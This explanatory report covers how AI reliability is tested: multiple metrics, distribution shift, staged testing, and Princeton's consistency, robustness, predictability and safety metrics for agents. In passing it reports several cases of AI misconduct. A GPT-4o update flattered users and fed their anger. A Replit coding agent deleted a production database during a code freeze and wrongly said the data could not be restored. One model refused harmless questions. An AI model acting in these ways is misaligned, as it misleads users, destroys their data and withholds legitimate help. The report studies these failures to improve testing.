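# Testing AI reliability with multiple metrics and with data from the operating environment

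## What AI reliability means and how it is tested

Reliability testing of artificial intelligence (AI) assesses, before and after release, whether an AI system will do its job dependably for its users. Developers usually begin by giving the system tasks with known answers and counting how many it gets right. The score measures performance only on those tasks and under test conditions. Field performance, meaning how well the system works in its actual setting with real inputs, users and consequences, can be much worse. Testers try to narrow the gap by using several metrics instead of one and test data that resemble real use.

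In 2025, an update to ChatGPT passed OpenAI's tests but failed within days of its release. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, a model that powered ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem in early usage and feedback. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

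OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual checks that the company ran on the update. Staff tested it on datasets for mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and in-house experts spent time talking to it. Safety tests focused mostly on what a malicious user could do with it. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of real users and looked at their ratings and usage patterns. The dataset results generally looked good and the users seemed to like the model. Some of the experts reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI based its decision to release the update on the numbers. Nothing suggests that the numbers were wrong, but none of them measured sycophancy, a risk that people at the company had been discussing for a while.

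### What the definitions settle and what they leave open

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) is the usual starting point for defining reliability. It is a chapter of the risk management framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now revising. It defines reliability as the "ability of an item to perform as required ...". Robustness is a system's ability "to maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances", which for NIST includes unanticipated uses. Both definitions come from an international standard that covers much more than AI. NIST also says that accuracy figures should be paired with a realistic test set that represents the conditions of expected use.

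CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, asks what "perform as required" means in this wording and which circumstances the "variety" includes. The answers depend on the details of each system.

If an airline wanted an AI system to handle refund requests, "as required" might mean only that the customer gets the right sum, or also that the system checks the customer's identity before paying and leaves all other bookings alone. The "given conditions" would include the languages customers write in, how many of their messages are incomplete, and how often the booking database fails to respond. The refund policy may well change during the "time interval". To define "without failure", the airline would have to decide which errors count, because it could probably tolerate a badly formatted reply every day but not a daily refund to the wrong person.

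How reliable a system needs to be also depends on its role. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a letter from researchers on NIST's draft guidance for testing language models, gives the example of an agent that is right 90% of the time, which may be enough if a person checks its work but far too little if nobody does.

Reliability also depends on whose requirements a system is tested against. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes reliability as the extent to which a system functions "as intended by the developer or user". But developers and users can want different things. In April 2025, users in OpenAI's A/B test rated an updated model as an improvement, although it failed by the company's own written rules of behaviour, which discourage sycophancy.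 More testing would not have resolved that conflict, so someone has to decide and write down what a system is for before its reliability can be tested.

### Models, agents and the parts of a test

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input into a prediction, a classification or new content such as text. In older kinds of AI, programmers wrote the rules. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats such programs as "just software", which ordinary software tests can handle. Most current models are built with machine learning. Developers show the program many examples and correct its wrong outputs, and the program develops a procedure that no one wrote. Training produces a set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how the model processes an input. A large language model, the kind used in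 chatbots, may have billions of parameters.

People usually use an AI model as part of a system, which also includes the model's standing instructions, its data sources and the software around it. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools such as a browser, a database or a code editor. An agent can do damage before anyone checks its work, whereas a person using a chatbot reads the answer before acting on it and has a chance to catch mistakes.

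In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. Fortune (2025) reported that this wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Jason Lemkin, the entrepreneur trying out the agent, got a reply that a rollback would not restore the data. This was wrong, and he recovered the data by hand. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, list the deletion among several failures of agents that had looked capable in internal assessments.

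Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded mainly with changes to the system around the model: an automatic separation between development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change the code. Part of the fault therefore lay in the access the system gave the agent. A test of the model alone, or in a sandbox with nothing valuable in it, could easily have missed this problem.

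Reliability tests have a few standard parts. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so people can compare systems. A run is one complete attempt by a system at one task. A grader decides whether the output passes, and may be a person, a program that checks the output against an answer key, or another AI model. A metric is a rule that turns observed behaviour into a number.

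Suppose the airline gives its refund agent 200 tasks, one run each, and the grader passes 170 of them. The success rate is 170/200, or 85%. The airline could use the same 200 records to calculate other metrics, such as how often the agent skipped the identity check or the average cost of a run. An agent can have a higher success rate than another and still skip the identity check more often.

Grading can also be wrong. The Princeton University researchers found errors in the answer key of τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. When the key is wrong, an agent can solve the task, report high confidence with good reason, and still be scored as overconfident.

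### How developers divide their data, and what the division misses

A model can do well on its training examples by memorising them, so developers divide their data into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the model's parameters and the validation set to choose among versions of the model and among settings. They keep the test set for a final estimate of the model's performance.

Choosing is itself a way of fitting a model to data, which is why the validation set cannot double as the test set. A team that tries fifty versions and keeps the one with the best score has partly selected for skill and partly for luck with those particular examples. (The name "validation set" invites confusion. Validation in NIST's vocabulary means objective evidence that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use, and a high score on a validation set is much weaker evidence than that.)

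Organisers of public evaluations have gone further and kept the test data from developers. In FERET, an early evaluation of face recognition, the organisers gave researchers one part of the data for building their algorithms and withheld the rest for supervised tests, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation Workshop Summary*, which covers a June 2021 meeting. Sealed test sets, which developers cannot see and testers rarely use, are now more necessary because developers train language models on huge collections of text that can include the questions of a public benchmark. Bengio and colleagues call this data contamination and say it inflates the model's score.

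Sealing the test set does not address distribution shift, which is a difference between the data developers used to build or test a system and the data it later receives. If a team randomly splits one pool of data into training, validation and test sets, the test set will resemble the training set, but data from the field may be quite different.

CSET explains the degrees of shift using the example of a model that recognises tumours in medical images. Images from the same sensor as the training images are in-distribution data. Images from another hospital's sensors, or from another manufacturer's, are near-distribution data, which are mostly similar but vary somewhat. Images of a tumour type that never appeared in training are out-of-distribution data, and the model should ideally flag them as something it cannot judge. A hospital could split its own scans correctly and keep the test set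 separate from training, yet still not learn how well the model will perform at another hospital.

Shift also occurs over time. Participants in the 2021 workshop discussed the example of using a text collection from the 1920s to parse the everyday speech of 2020. Even if such a collection contains no errors, it describes conditions other than the "given conditions" in which someone now wants to use the system.

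### Developmental and operational testing

Engineers in other fields have long had to ask whether test-bench results will hold elsewhere. The US Air Force set up its Air Force Test Center in 1951, partly to reduce an unacceptable rate of aircraft mishaps. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Department of the Air Force (DAF), describes the practice that developed there, which divides testing into two kinds.

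Developmental testing guides engineers as they build a system. They check components, then subsystems, then the integration of hardware and software, and compare the results with the technical specification and the contract. Operational testing checks whether typical users can accomplish their mission with the finished system, in the environment where the service plans to use it and under conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange. An aircraft can meet its full specification and still fail operational testing, for instance because a tired crew cannot work the displays.

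The Air Force traditionally ran developmental testing and operational testing as separate phases, one after the other. A system that failed developmental testing went back to its engineers, and one that failed operational testing went back to the developmental stage. A system went into service only after passing both. A master plan fixed the thresholds, criteria and decision points, and a system could not move to the next phase until it met the thresholds.

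The National Academies committee concluded that this approach, which had worked well for most weapon systems over some 70 years, breaks down when testers apply it to AI. Much of the reason is that AI test results are harder to generalise. Engineers who load a wing to two different weights learn a good deal about how it will behave under the weights in between, but tests of a learned model give no such assurance. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that outputs can be unpredictable and that a small change in the input can alter them. Michael Hind of IBM Research said at the 2021 workshop that testers can often define the corner cases of ordinary software in advance, whereas those of machine learning are often ill-defined or unknown.

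Testers also cannot make up for this by reading the model as they would read a program. Its parameters generally have no plain meaning in terms of the problem, and Bengio and colleagues note that researchers often cannot trace how a given input led to a given output. Testers must therefore rely mostly on the behaviour they observed on the inputs they tried.

A test result applies only to the version tested, and models change often. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year before its account of the sycophancy episode. Each combined smaller changes that staff had often tested individually. The company's early assessment was that changes in the April update that had each looked beneficial alone may together have made the model sycophantic. This is a problem for any method that approves changes individually and then assumes they will work well together.

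The National Academies committee considers it certain that a deployed model will meet conditions absent from its training data. Its developers must then watch for the change, collect the new cases, retrain the model, and test it again under both old and new conditions. Developmental testing thus continues after release. The Department of Defense guidebook therefore treats testing as a continuum that starts with the earliest design work.

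The distinction is still useful even where the strict sequence is no longer followed. Jane Pinelis, then of the US Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, described four pillars of its AI testing at the 2021 workshop: tests of the algorithm on reserved data, integration with the rest of the system, integration with the people who use it, and operational tests. A good result on reserved data is evidence about the algorithm, but much weaker evidence about how well the whole system will work for a typical user on an ordinary day.

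### What to measure, on what data, and at which stage

There is no settled method for applying this practice to current AI. NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments that ran until 31 March 2026, that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". The draft it sought comments on focuses on capability, meaning what a model can do, and the Princeton University researchers urged NIST to cover reliability as well.

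Testing a system for reliability requires deciding what to measure, on what data, and at which stage. A good decision on one does not make up for a bad decision on another. OpenAI's A/B test used real conversations with users and took place before the full release, when the company could still have held the update back. But it measured whether people liked the answers, which favours flattering ones. A developer of the tumour model might choose good metrics but compute them all on scans from a single sensor. An airline that chooses the right metrics and data but tests its refund agent only once will have results for a version that the next update replaces.

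## What a single score leaves out

The simplest metric is accuracy, the share of cases that a system gets right. It weights all cases and all errors equally, so a system can score well even if it fails on the rare cases that matter most, or if its failures all fall on one group of users.

### Rare events

Suppose the airline with the refund agent also uses a model to flag fraudulent refund requests. Out of 10,000 requests, 100 are fraudulent. Testers sort the results into a confusion matrix, a table that sets the model's decisions against the truth:

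| | Model flags the request | Model lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent (100) | 80 | 20 |
| Honest (9,900) | 200 | 9,700 |

The model is right on 9,780 of the 10,000 requests, so its accuracy is 97.8%. A program that never flagged anything would be right on all 9,900 honest requests and reach 99% accuracy without catching any fraud.

Recall and precision show the difference. Recall is the share of real frauds that the model catches, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The program that flags nothing has a recall of zero. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are fraudulent, here 80 out of 280, or about 29%. This is low enough that staff who follow up the model's flags will find an honest customer about seven times in ten.

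Precision also depends on the base rate, which is how common fraud is in the data. Because fraud is rare, a developer might build a test set that is half fraud and half honest requests. The model would still catch 80% of the frauds and wrongly flag about 2% of the honest requests. On 10,000 requests from this set, that means 4,000 correct flags and about 101 false ones, so precision is nearly 98%. The airline would read 98% in the test report but get 29% in the field from the same model.

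People often combine precision and recall into one number, the F1 score. It is twice their product divided by their sum, which for this model equals 2 × 80 / (2 × 80 + 200 + 20), or 0.42. F1 is low whenever either part is low, so the program that flags nothing scores badly. But a narrower filter that catches only 29 frauds, misses 71 and wrongly flags 9 honest requests also has an F1 of 0.42. If a missed fraud costs the airline $500 and checking a flagged request costs $5, the original model costs $11,400 and the narrow filter $35,690. If a check costs $150 instead, the narrow filter costs less. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, and the airline may have no reason to do so.

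### Good averages and failing groups

Suppose the airline tests its refund agent on 1,000 requests, 900 in English and 100 in Portuguese. The agent handles 864 of the English requests correctly (96%) but only 40 of the Portuguese ones (40%). Its overall success rate is 90.4%, which doesn't show that it fails on most Portuguese requests.

An update then raises the English figure to 98% and lowers the Portuguese figure to 30%. The overall rate rises to 91.2%, so a team that watches only the average would release the update. If half the customers wrote in Portuguese, the same update would lower the overall rate from 68% to 64%. An average over groups therefore depends on the mix of cases in the test as well as on the system.

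Reporting results by group can show what a single score leaves out, but only for groups that testers have thought of and recorded. Each split also leaves fewer cases per group, which makes the figures noisier.

### Five metrics for more than 500 vision models

Worked examples prove only that a model can score well on one metric and poorly on another. A Stanford University team, with funding from CSET, studied how often this happens in real models. In *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023) evaluated 234 publicly available models and 287 that they trained themselves. Each model performed one of three tasks: recognising 182 animal species in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, classifying land use in satellite images, or detecting breast cancer in microscope images of lymph nodes. Each dataset contained a real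 distribution shift, such as new cameras, later years or a different hospital.

The researchers scored every model on five metrics:

- accuracy on unseen images from the same source as the training images
- robustness to distribution shift, meaning accuracy on shifted images divided by accuracy on familiar ones, averaged over two real shifts and one artificial corruption
- adversarial robustness, the same kind of ratio for images that an attacker has altered very slightly in order to cause errors
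- calibration, the agreement between a model's stated confidence and its actual rate of success, on both familiar and shifted images
- out-of-distribution detection, or how well a model's outputs separate images that belong to its task from images that do not, such as tissue slides or random noise given to a wildlife model.

They then grouped the models by training approach, subtracted each group's average and looked for correlations in what remained. For most pairs of metrics, R² was below 0.2, meaning that one metric accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in the other. The clearest exception was that, on all three tasks, models more robust to distribution shift also tended to be better calibrated. Accuracy and adversarial robustness had a weak negative relationship.

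Many changes to training improved one metric and did little for the rest. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's confidence after training without changing its answers, usually improved calibration and had no strong effect on the other metrics. Adversarial training, which adds images altered to fool the model to the training data, was the only approach that consistently and substantially raised adversarial robustness. On the wildlife task, it always reduced accuracy and robustness to distribution shift to some extent. Methods that use information about subgroups are meant to improve robustness to distribution shift, but they did not do so consistently.

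Pre-training was more broadly useful. A developer takes a model already trained on a large general collection of images and fine-tunes it, or trains it further, on the task at hand. On the wildlife task, this substantially improved robustness to distribution shift, calibration and out-of-distribution detection. Across the three tasks, the best fine-tuned models gained an average of about 0.08 on a combined score, the mean of the five metrics on a scale from 0 to 1. However, fine-tuned models did much worse than the baseline on adversarial robustness in the cancer task.

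The paper also reports broad gains from two other techniques. Ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models, gained 0.12 on average. Data augmentation, which adds edited copies of the training images, gained about 0.08. CSET's published summary of the paper says augmentation brought no clear improvement in calibration, but the paper itself reports that the best augmented models made their largest gains there. The paper is more detailed and probably the better guide, although its figures for gains compare only the best models of each approach.

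Some techniques improve several metrics even though the metrics are nearly independent. This can happen because the correlations come from comparing models built in similar ways, while pre-training changes how developers build the model. The metrics were more closely related among the fine-tuned models, so the near-independence may be weaker among today's models, nearly all of which start from pre-training. The study covered only image classification. The team also chose many training settings at random, so a technique that failed in the study might work with better settings.

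Based on these results, CSET warns that unmeasured properties, including real-world performance, may not improve when the measured ones do. It advises regulators against writing a single technical specification or test procedure for reliability.

### Why equal scores can come from different models

Corso and colleagues attribute the weak correlations to underspecification, meaning that the training data and the test score do not determine which of many possible models a developer gets. In a 2020 study at Google, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues found that models built by nearly identical procedures, with equally good scores on held-out data, could perform differently in stress tests, which probe particular weaknesses.

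Suppose a tumour detector is trained on slides from one hospital, where slides with tumours happen to have a slightly darker stain. One version of the model learns to detect tumours by the shape of the cells and another by the colour of the stain. Both score 95% on held-out slides from that hospital, because both rules work there. The version that relies on colour fails at a hospital with a different stain. The developers could not have found out which version they had by testing on the held-out slides, or even on a larger number of slides from the same hospital.

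Pre-training seemed a promising response early on. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reported that pre-trained models were better at detecting unfamiliar inputs and estimating their own uncertainty. *Plex* (2022) later assessed pre-trained models on ten types of reliability task, with both images and text. One of its metrics is the accuracy of a system that can pass uncertain cases to someone who knows the answer, which reasonably approximates an AI system working with an expert.

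*An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* (2023) compared 100 pre-trained models on five datasets, measuring accuracy and calibration under distribution shift. Choosing a better pre-trained model brought larger improvements than using a better training algorithm. Pre-training helps, but developers still have to measure how pre-trained models differ.

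### Easy questions and repeated tries

Current language models have a similar problem. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on questions that most people find easy. One question is how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants that have, for example, different names or a different layout.

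The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, also calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on all four runs of each. This measure extends pass^k, the chance that all k runs of one task succeed. The same five models averaged 86% on it, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

Some drop in the score is inevitable when a model has to be right 16 times in a row, but the size of the drop depends on how the errors are spread. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 95.6% on a single try. If its errors were independent of each other, it would get all 16 answers right only about 49% of the time, since 0.956 to the power of 16 is 0.49. It scored 80.5% because its errors clustered on certain questions. Two models with the same single-try score could differ a great deal on this measure, which matters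 to users who need dependable results.

The results also vary by type of question. For each of four models, the table shows the single-try score and the share of families the model would get entirely right.

| Model | Single try, all questions | All 16 right, all families | All 16 right, mathematics and algorithms | All 16 right, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
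| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 92.5% | 68.9% | 93.3% | 47.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |

Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Claude Opus 5.5 score similarly on a single try but are 18 points apart on mathematics and algorithms. Hydrogen is dependable on those questions but gets fewer than half of the vision families entirely right. Someone who wants a model to read photographs of damaged luggage would learn little from the overall score. Across all 18 models, visual perception errors made up 73% of wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less with images than with symbols and text.

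The researchers kept a question only if at least one model in a trial panel had got it wrong, so the test is harder than a random sample of easy questions, and these figures are not failure rates for everyday use. People working alone without tools got 90.8% of the original questions right, but the study did not test them for consistency. The scores also depend on a judgement about what counts as failure. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to answer a few harmless questions, and its score would have been 67.4% instead of 63.0% if the researchers had counted those refusals and a handful of technical failures as correct.

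### Knowing and guessing

An accuracy score does not distinguish a wrong answer from an "I don't know." Artificial Analysis separates the two in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Among the questions a model did not get right, the firm calculates the share on which the model gave a wrong answer rather than a partial answer or none. The firm calls this the hallucination rate, though "guessing rate" is a closer description.

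Guessing rates differ widely among leading models. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. In the firm's current ranking, two Gemini 4 models, Carbon at medium effort and Argon at high effort, have the lowest rate, 4%. The firm changed the set of questions in between, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. If two models each got 700 out of 1,000 questions right, their accuracy would be the same, but on the remaining 300 questions a model with a guessing rate of 51% would give 153 wrong answers, while one with a rate of 4% would give 12.

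One of the two metrics can also improve much more than the other. GPT-6 Astra's 51% was down from its predecessor's 92% on the same version of the test, while accuracy rose only modestly. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would have missed most of the improvement.

The guessing rate is no better as a single score, because a model that declined every question would have a perfect rate of 0%. LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters if its name is accurate, has the third-lowest rate in the firm's ranking, at 8%.

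Artificial Analysis therefore also publishes a net score from −100 to 100, which rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and neither rewards nor penalises refusals. When the test launched in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 67 on a version of the test from which the firm has removed questions that had become too easy.

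Fable's accuracy is 79%. If the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, as the scale suggests, Fable gives about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions. That would mean it guesses on somewhat more than half of the questions it cannot answer, and leads because there are relatively few such questions. The net score is a sensible compromise, but a model with 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones would score 50, and so would a model with 50 right answers and 50 refusals, even though a pharmacist checking drug interactions should strongly prefer the second model.

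### When one number is enough

A single score helps people choose a model, because with ten metrics and no agreed weights they can justify almost any choice. Fixing the score in advance also makes it harder for vendors to advertise whichever metric flatters their product, and it gives developers a clear target.

A single score also works when the metrics are correlated. In Humanity's First Exam, ranking the 18 models by single-try accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by success on whole families, except that two pairs of neighbours swap places. Accuracy on familiar data often predicts accuracy on shifted data too, though not for every dataset. A buyer making a rough first selection among models of very different quality may need only one good score.

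A single score works less well for deciding whether a model is good enough. Twelve of the 18 models exceed 90% on a single try, but only GPT-6.2 Astra exceeds 90% when scored on whole families. A broad composite score can also hide large differences between models. On the Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 59 at their top effort settings, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). On whole families in Humanity's First Exam, they are more than 17 points apart.

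Corso and colleagues gave their five metrics equal weight, but acknowledged that the average loses detail and that the weights should depend on the application. A model that scores 0.9 on four metrics and 0.1 on adversarial robustness averages 0.74, the same as a model that scores 0.74 on all five. The low robustness might not matter for a wildlife camera, but it would disqualify the model for use in a filter that people are actively trying to fool.

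GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about long professional documents, gives credit for a task only when the answer meets every criterion, so strengths on some criteria cannot make up for failures on others. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the leading model in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, passed 33.2% of the tasks.

The best single scores come from people who know what each kind of error costs. The airline could fairly compare its fraud filters by total cost in dollars, because it can put a price on a missed fraud and on an unnecessary check. When people can't agree on these prices, a team can set a minimum for each important metric, such as recall or success on Portuguese requests, and choose the most accurate version that meets them all.

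## Measuring consistency, robustness, predictability and severity of failure

A team that wants to set minimum reliability standards for an agent needs metrics for how it fails as well as how often. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University proposed 12 such metrics and used them to compare agents built on 15 models. They borrowed the idea from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where regulators look beyond average performance. For example, a reactor's protection system must respond the same way every time, and aviation's target is at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

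The metrics fall into four families: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Safety here covers only how often an agent breaks its rules and how much harm results. Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The researchers tried to make the metrics independent of accuracy, so that an agent would not score better just by solving more tasks.

### Consistency

Suppose an airline compares two refund agents on ten tasks. Agent A always solves eight of them and never solves the other two. Agent B solves each task 80% of the time. Both have a success rate of 80%, but the airline can find A's two weak tasks and send requests like those to staff. B may refuse a refund today that it would have granted yesterday, and the airline can't tell from the request which will happen.

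Two metrics bring out the difference. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. According to *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on multi-stage analysis, pass@k goes back to a 2021 paper on code-writing models and pass^k to τ-bench in 2024. If an agent solves a task with probability p, and its runs are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

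pass^k = pᵏ

and testers average the results over all tasks.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass@5 | 0.80 | 0.9997 |
| pass^5 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

Extra attempts don't help A. B solves almost any task within five tries, but it succeeds on all five only a third of the time. A programmer might well prefer B, because he can run it five times, test each version of the code and keep one that works. An airline can't do the same with refunds, because each refund takes effect when it is issued.

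The last row of the table is the first of the twelve Princeton metrics. Testers run each task K times, find the share p of runs that succeed, and calculate

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

A pass/fail result has a variance of p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), or (2p − 1)². A task scores 1 if all its runs agree and 0 if they split evenly. A low score means users can't count on getting the same result twice.

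The study's preprint used a different formula, which divided each task's sample variance by p(1 − p). That ratio exceeds 1 whenever the runs disagree, so the score was negative and the software raised it to zero. Agent B would have scored 0, the same as a coin toss. Four readers independently reported the mistake, and Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, uses the corrected formula. Consistency figures from the preprint therefore can't be compared with current ones.

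The corrected metric still overstates consistency when there are few runs. B will sometimes succeed in all five runs of a task by luck and look perfectly consistent. On average, this adds 4p(1 − p)/K to the score, so five runs per task would give B about 0.49 instead of 0.36. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would score 0.20 instead of 0.

Outcome consistency also scores steady failure as highly as steady success. GAIA, one of the study's two benchmarks, consists of questions that require web browsing and several steps of reasoning. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the weakest of the 15 agents solves 12.9% of the tasks, yet its outcome consistency of 0.84 ties for the highest. If an agent goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its outcome consistency falls. This scoring is defensible because users can plan around steady failure, but readers need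 to see accuracy or pass^k alongside it.

Two more metrics compare trajectories, meaning the sequences of actions an agent takes. Distributional trajectory consistency shows whether the agent uses the same types of action equally often in each run:

distributional consistency = 1 − average Jensen–Shannon divergence between pairs of runs

For two runs with action shares P and Q, whose average is M, the divergence is ½KL(P‖M) + ½KL(Q‖M), where KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. It is zero if the shares are identical. Princeton's *Methodology* page uses the square root of this divergence and compares only successful runs because failures may differ for unrelated reasons.

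Sequential trajectory consistency also takes account of order:

sequential consistency = 1 − average of (edit distance ÷ length of the longer run)

The edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other. Suppose the refund agent looks up the booking, reads the policy, checks the customer's identity and pays. On the next run, it checks identity first and then does the rest in the same order. The two runs contain the same actions, so distributional consistency is 1. Moving the identity check takes one deletion and one insertion, so sequential consistency is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. If distributional consistency is low, the agent may skip or add kinds of steps from one run to the next. Even if only sequential consistency is low, auditors can't approve one procedure and assume that the agent will follow it.

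The last consistency metric concerns cost, time, number of calls and other resources:

resource consistency = exp(−average of standard deviation ÷ mean)

If five runs of a task cost $1, $1, $1, $1 and $6, the mean and the standard deviation are both $2. On cost alone, the agent therefore scores exp(−1), or 0.37. A company using this agent would struggle to set a budget or promise customers a response time.

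### Robustness

The three robustness metrics share a formula:

robustness = accuracy under changed conditions ÷ normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1

An agent that solves 80% of its tasks normally and 68% after a change scores 0.85, the second rate divided by the first. The ratio compares averages, so a change that breaks ten tasks and fixes ten others would produce a perfect score.

To measure fault robustness, test software makes 20% of tool calls fail at random, mostly with timeouts, server errors and rate-limit errors. A low score means that a brief outage can make the agent give up or treat an error message as an answer. The paper describes the agent retrying failed calls, but in its pseudocode the test software itself makes up to three retries, which succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent therefore has to deal with a fault in only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5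 × 0.3), which makes the test milder than the 20% rate suggests.

To measure environment robustness, testers change the format of the data an agent works with but not its content. For example, a departure time of "14:00:00" becomes "2:00 PM", and a field named "flight_number" becomes "flightNumber". A routine update to a booking database could break an agent that scores low on this test.

The prompt robustness test used GPT-4o to rewrite each task in five ways, with the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments of real users. An agent with a low score works for customers who happen to phrase their request the right way and fails for others who ask for the same thing.

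### Predictability

Users can cope with an unreliable agent more easily if it warns them when it is likely to be wrong. After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence in its work from 0 to 100. More sophisticated methods exist, but some require access to a model's internal values, which commercial providers generally don't give, and others need labelled training data or a second model.

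To measure calibration, testers sort the tasks into ten bins by stated confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its success rate:

calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |success rate in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here N is the number of tasks and n_b is the number of tasks in bin b. If calibration is low, perhaps only half of the payments made under a rule such as "pay automatically above 90% confidence" will be correct.

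Discrimination concerns the order of the confidence scores. Testers pair every success with every failure:

discrimination = share of pairs in which the success has the higher confidence

The dashboard counts a tie as half, but the formula in the paper omits this. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, so users can't tell from the agent's confidence which results to check.

The Brier score covers both properties. With c for the stated confidence and y for the result (1 for success, 0 for failure),

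Brier score = 1 − average of (c − y)²

An agent does best on this score, on average, by reporting its honest estimate. A low score means its confidence is a poor guide to individual results, because it is too high or too low, or because the agent can't tell good work from bad.

Suppose agents C and D each solve 70 of 100 tasks. C gives every task a confidence of 70%. D gives 90% to the tasks it solves and 20% to those it fails.

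| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.79 | 0.98 |

C is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help staff decide which results to check. If they have time to review 30 cases, they would catch about nine of C's 30 failures by choosing at random, but all 30 of D's by reviewing its least confident results.

The most accurate agent on GAIA, at 79.2%, shows a similar pattern in practice, with a calibration of 0.79 but a discrimination of only 0.57.

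### Compliance and harm severity

For the safety metrics, GPT-4o read the record of each run and looked for broken rules. On customer-service tasks, the rules included checking the customer's identity, charging and refunding the right amount, making no unauthorised changes, and refusing exceptions to policy however hard the customer pushed. Compliance is simply

compliance = tasks without a violation ÷ all tasks

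An agent can break a rule and still complete its task, but when compliance is low, users are relying on luck to avoid harm. If the agent skips the identity check and the caller happens to be the account holder, nothing bad happens, but the next caller could be a thief.

Harm severity covers only the tasks with violations. The judge's ratings translate into weights of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high, and the worst violation in each task counts:

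harm severity score = 1 − average weight of the worst violation, over tasks with a violation

Despite its name, the severity metric gives a high score when harm is mild, and a low score means that violations tend to be serious, such as exposing another customer's data. An agent that stops making small mistakes can get a lower score, because the average then includes only its serious violations. The metric therefore makes sense only together with compliance.

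The two combine into an expected risk:

safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm severity score)

Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 requests and breaks a rule in 20 of them. Sixteen of the violations are low severity, with a weight of 0.25, and four are high severity, with a weight of 1. Compliance is 0.98. The average weight of the violations is (16 × 0.25 + 4 × 1)/20 = 0.4, so the harm severity score is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Safety is 1 − 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.992, although four customers may have suffered serious harm.

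### Combining the metrics

The overall reliability score is an average of averages. Consistency is the mean of outcome, trajectory and resource consistency, with the two trajectory metrics averaged first so that they don't count double. Robustness is the mean of its three metrics. The Brier score stands for predictability by itself, since it already reflects both calibration and discrimination. Then

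overall reliability = (consistency + predictability + robustness) ÷ 3

The dashboard's leading agent scores 0.82, 0.84 and 0.94 on the three families, which gives 0.87.

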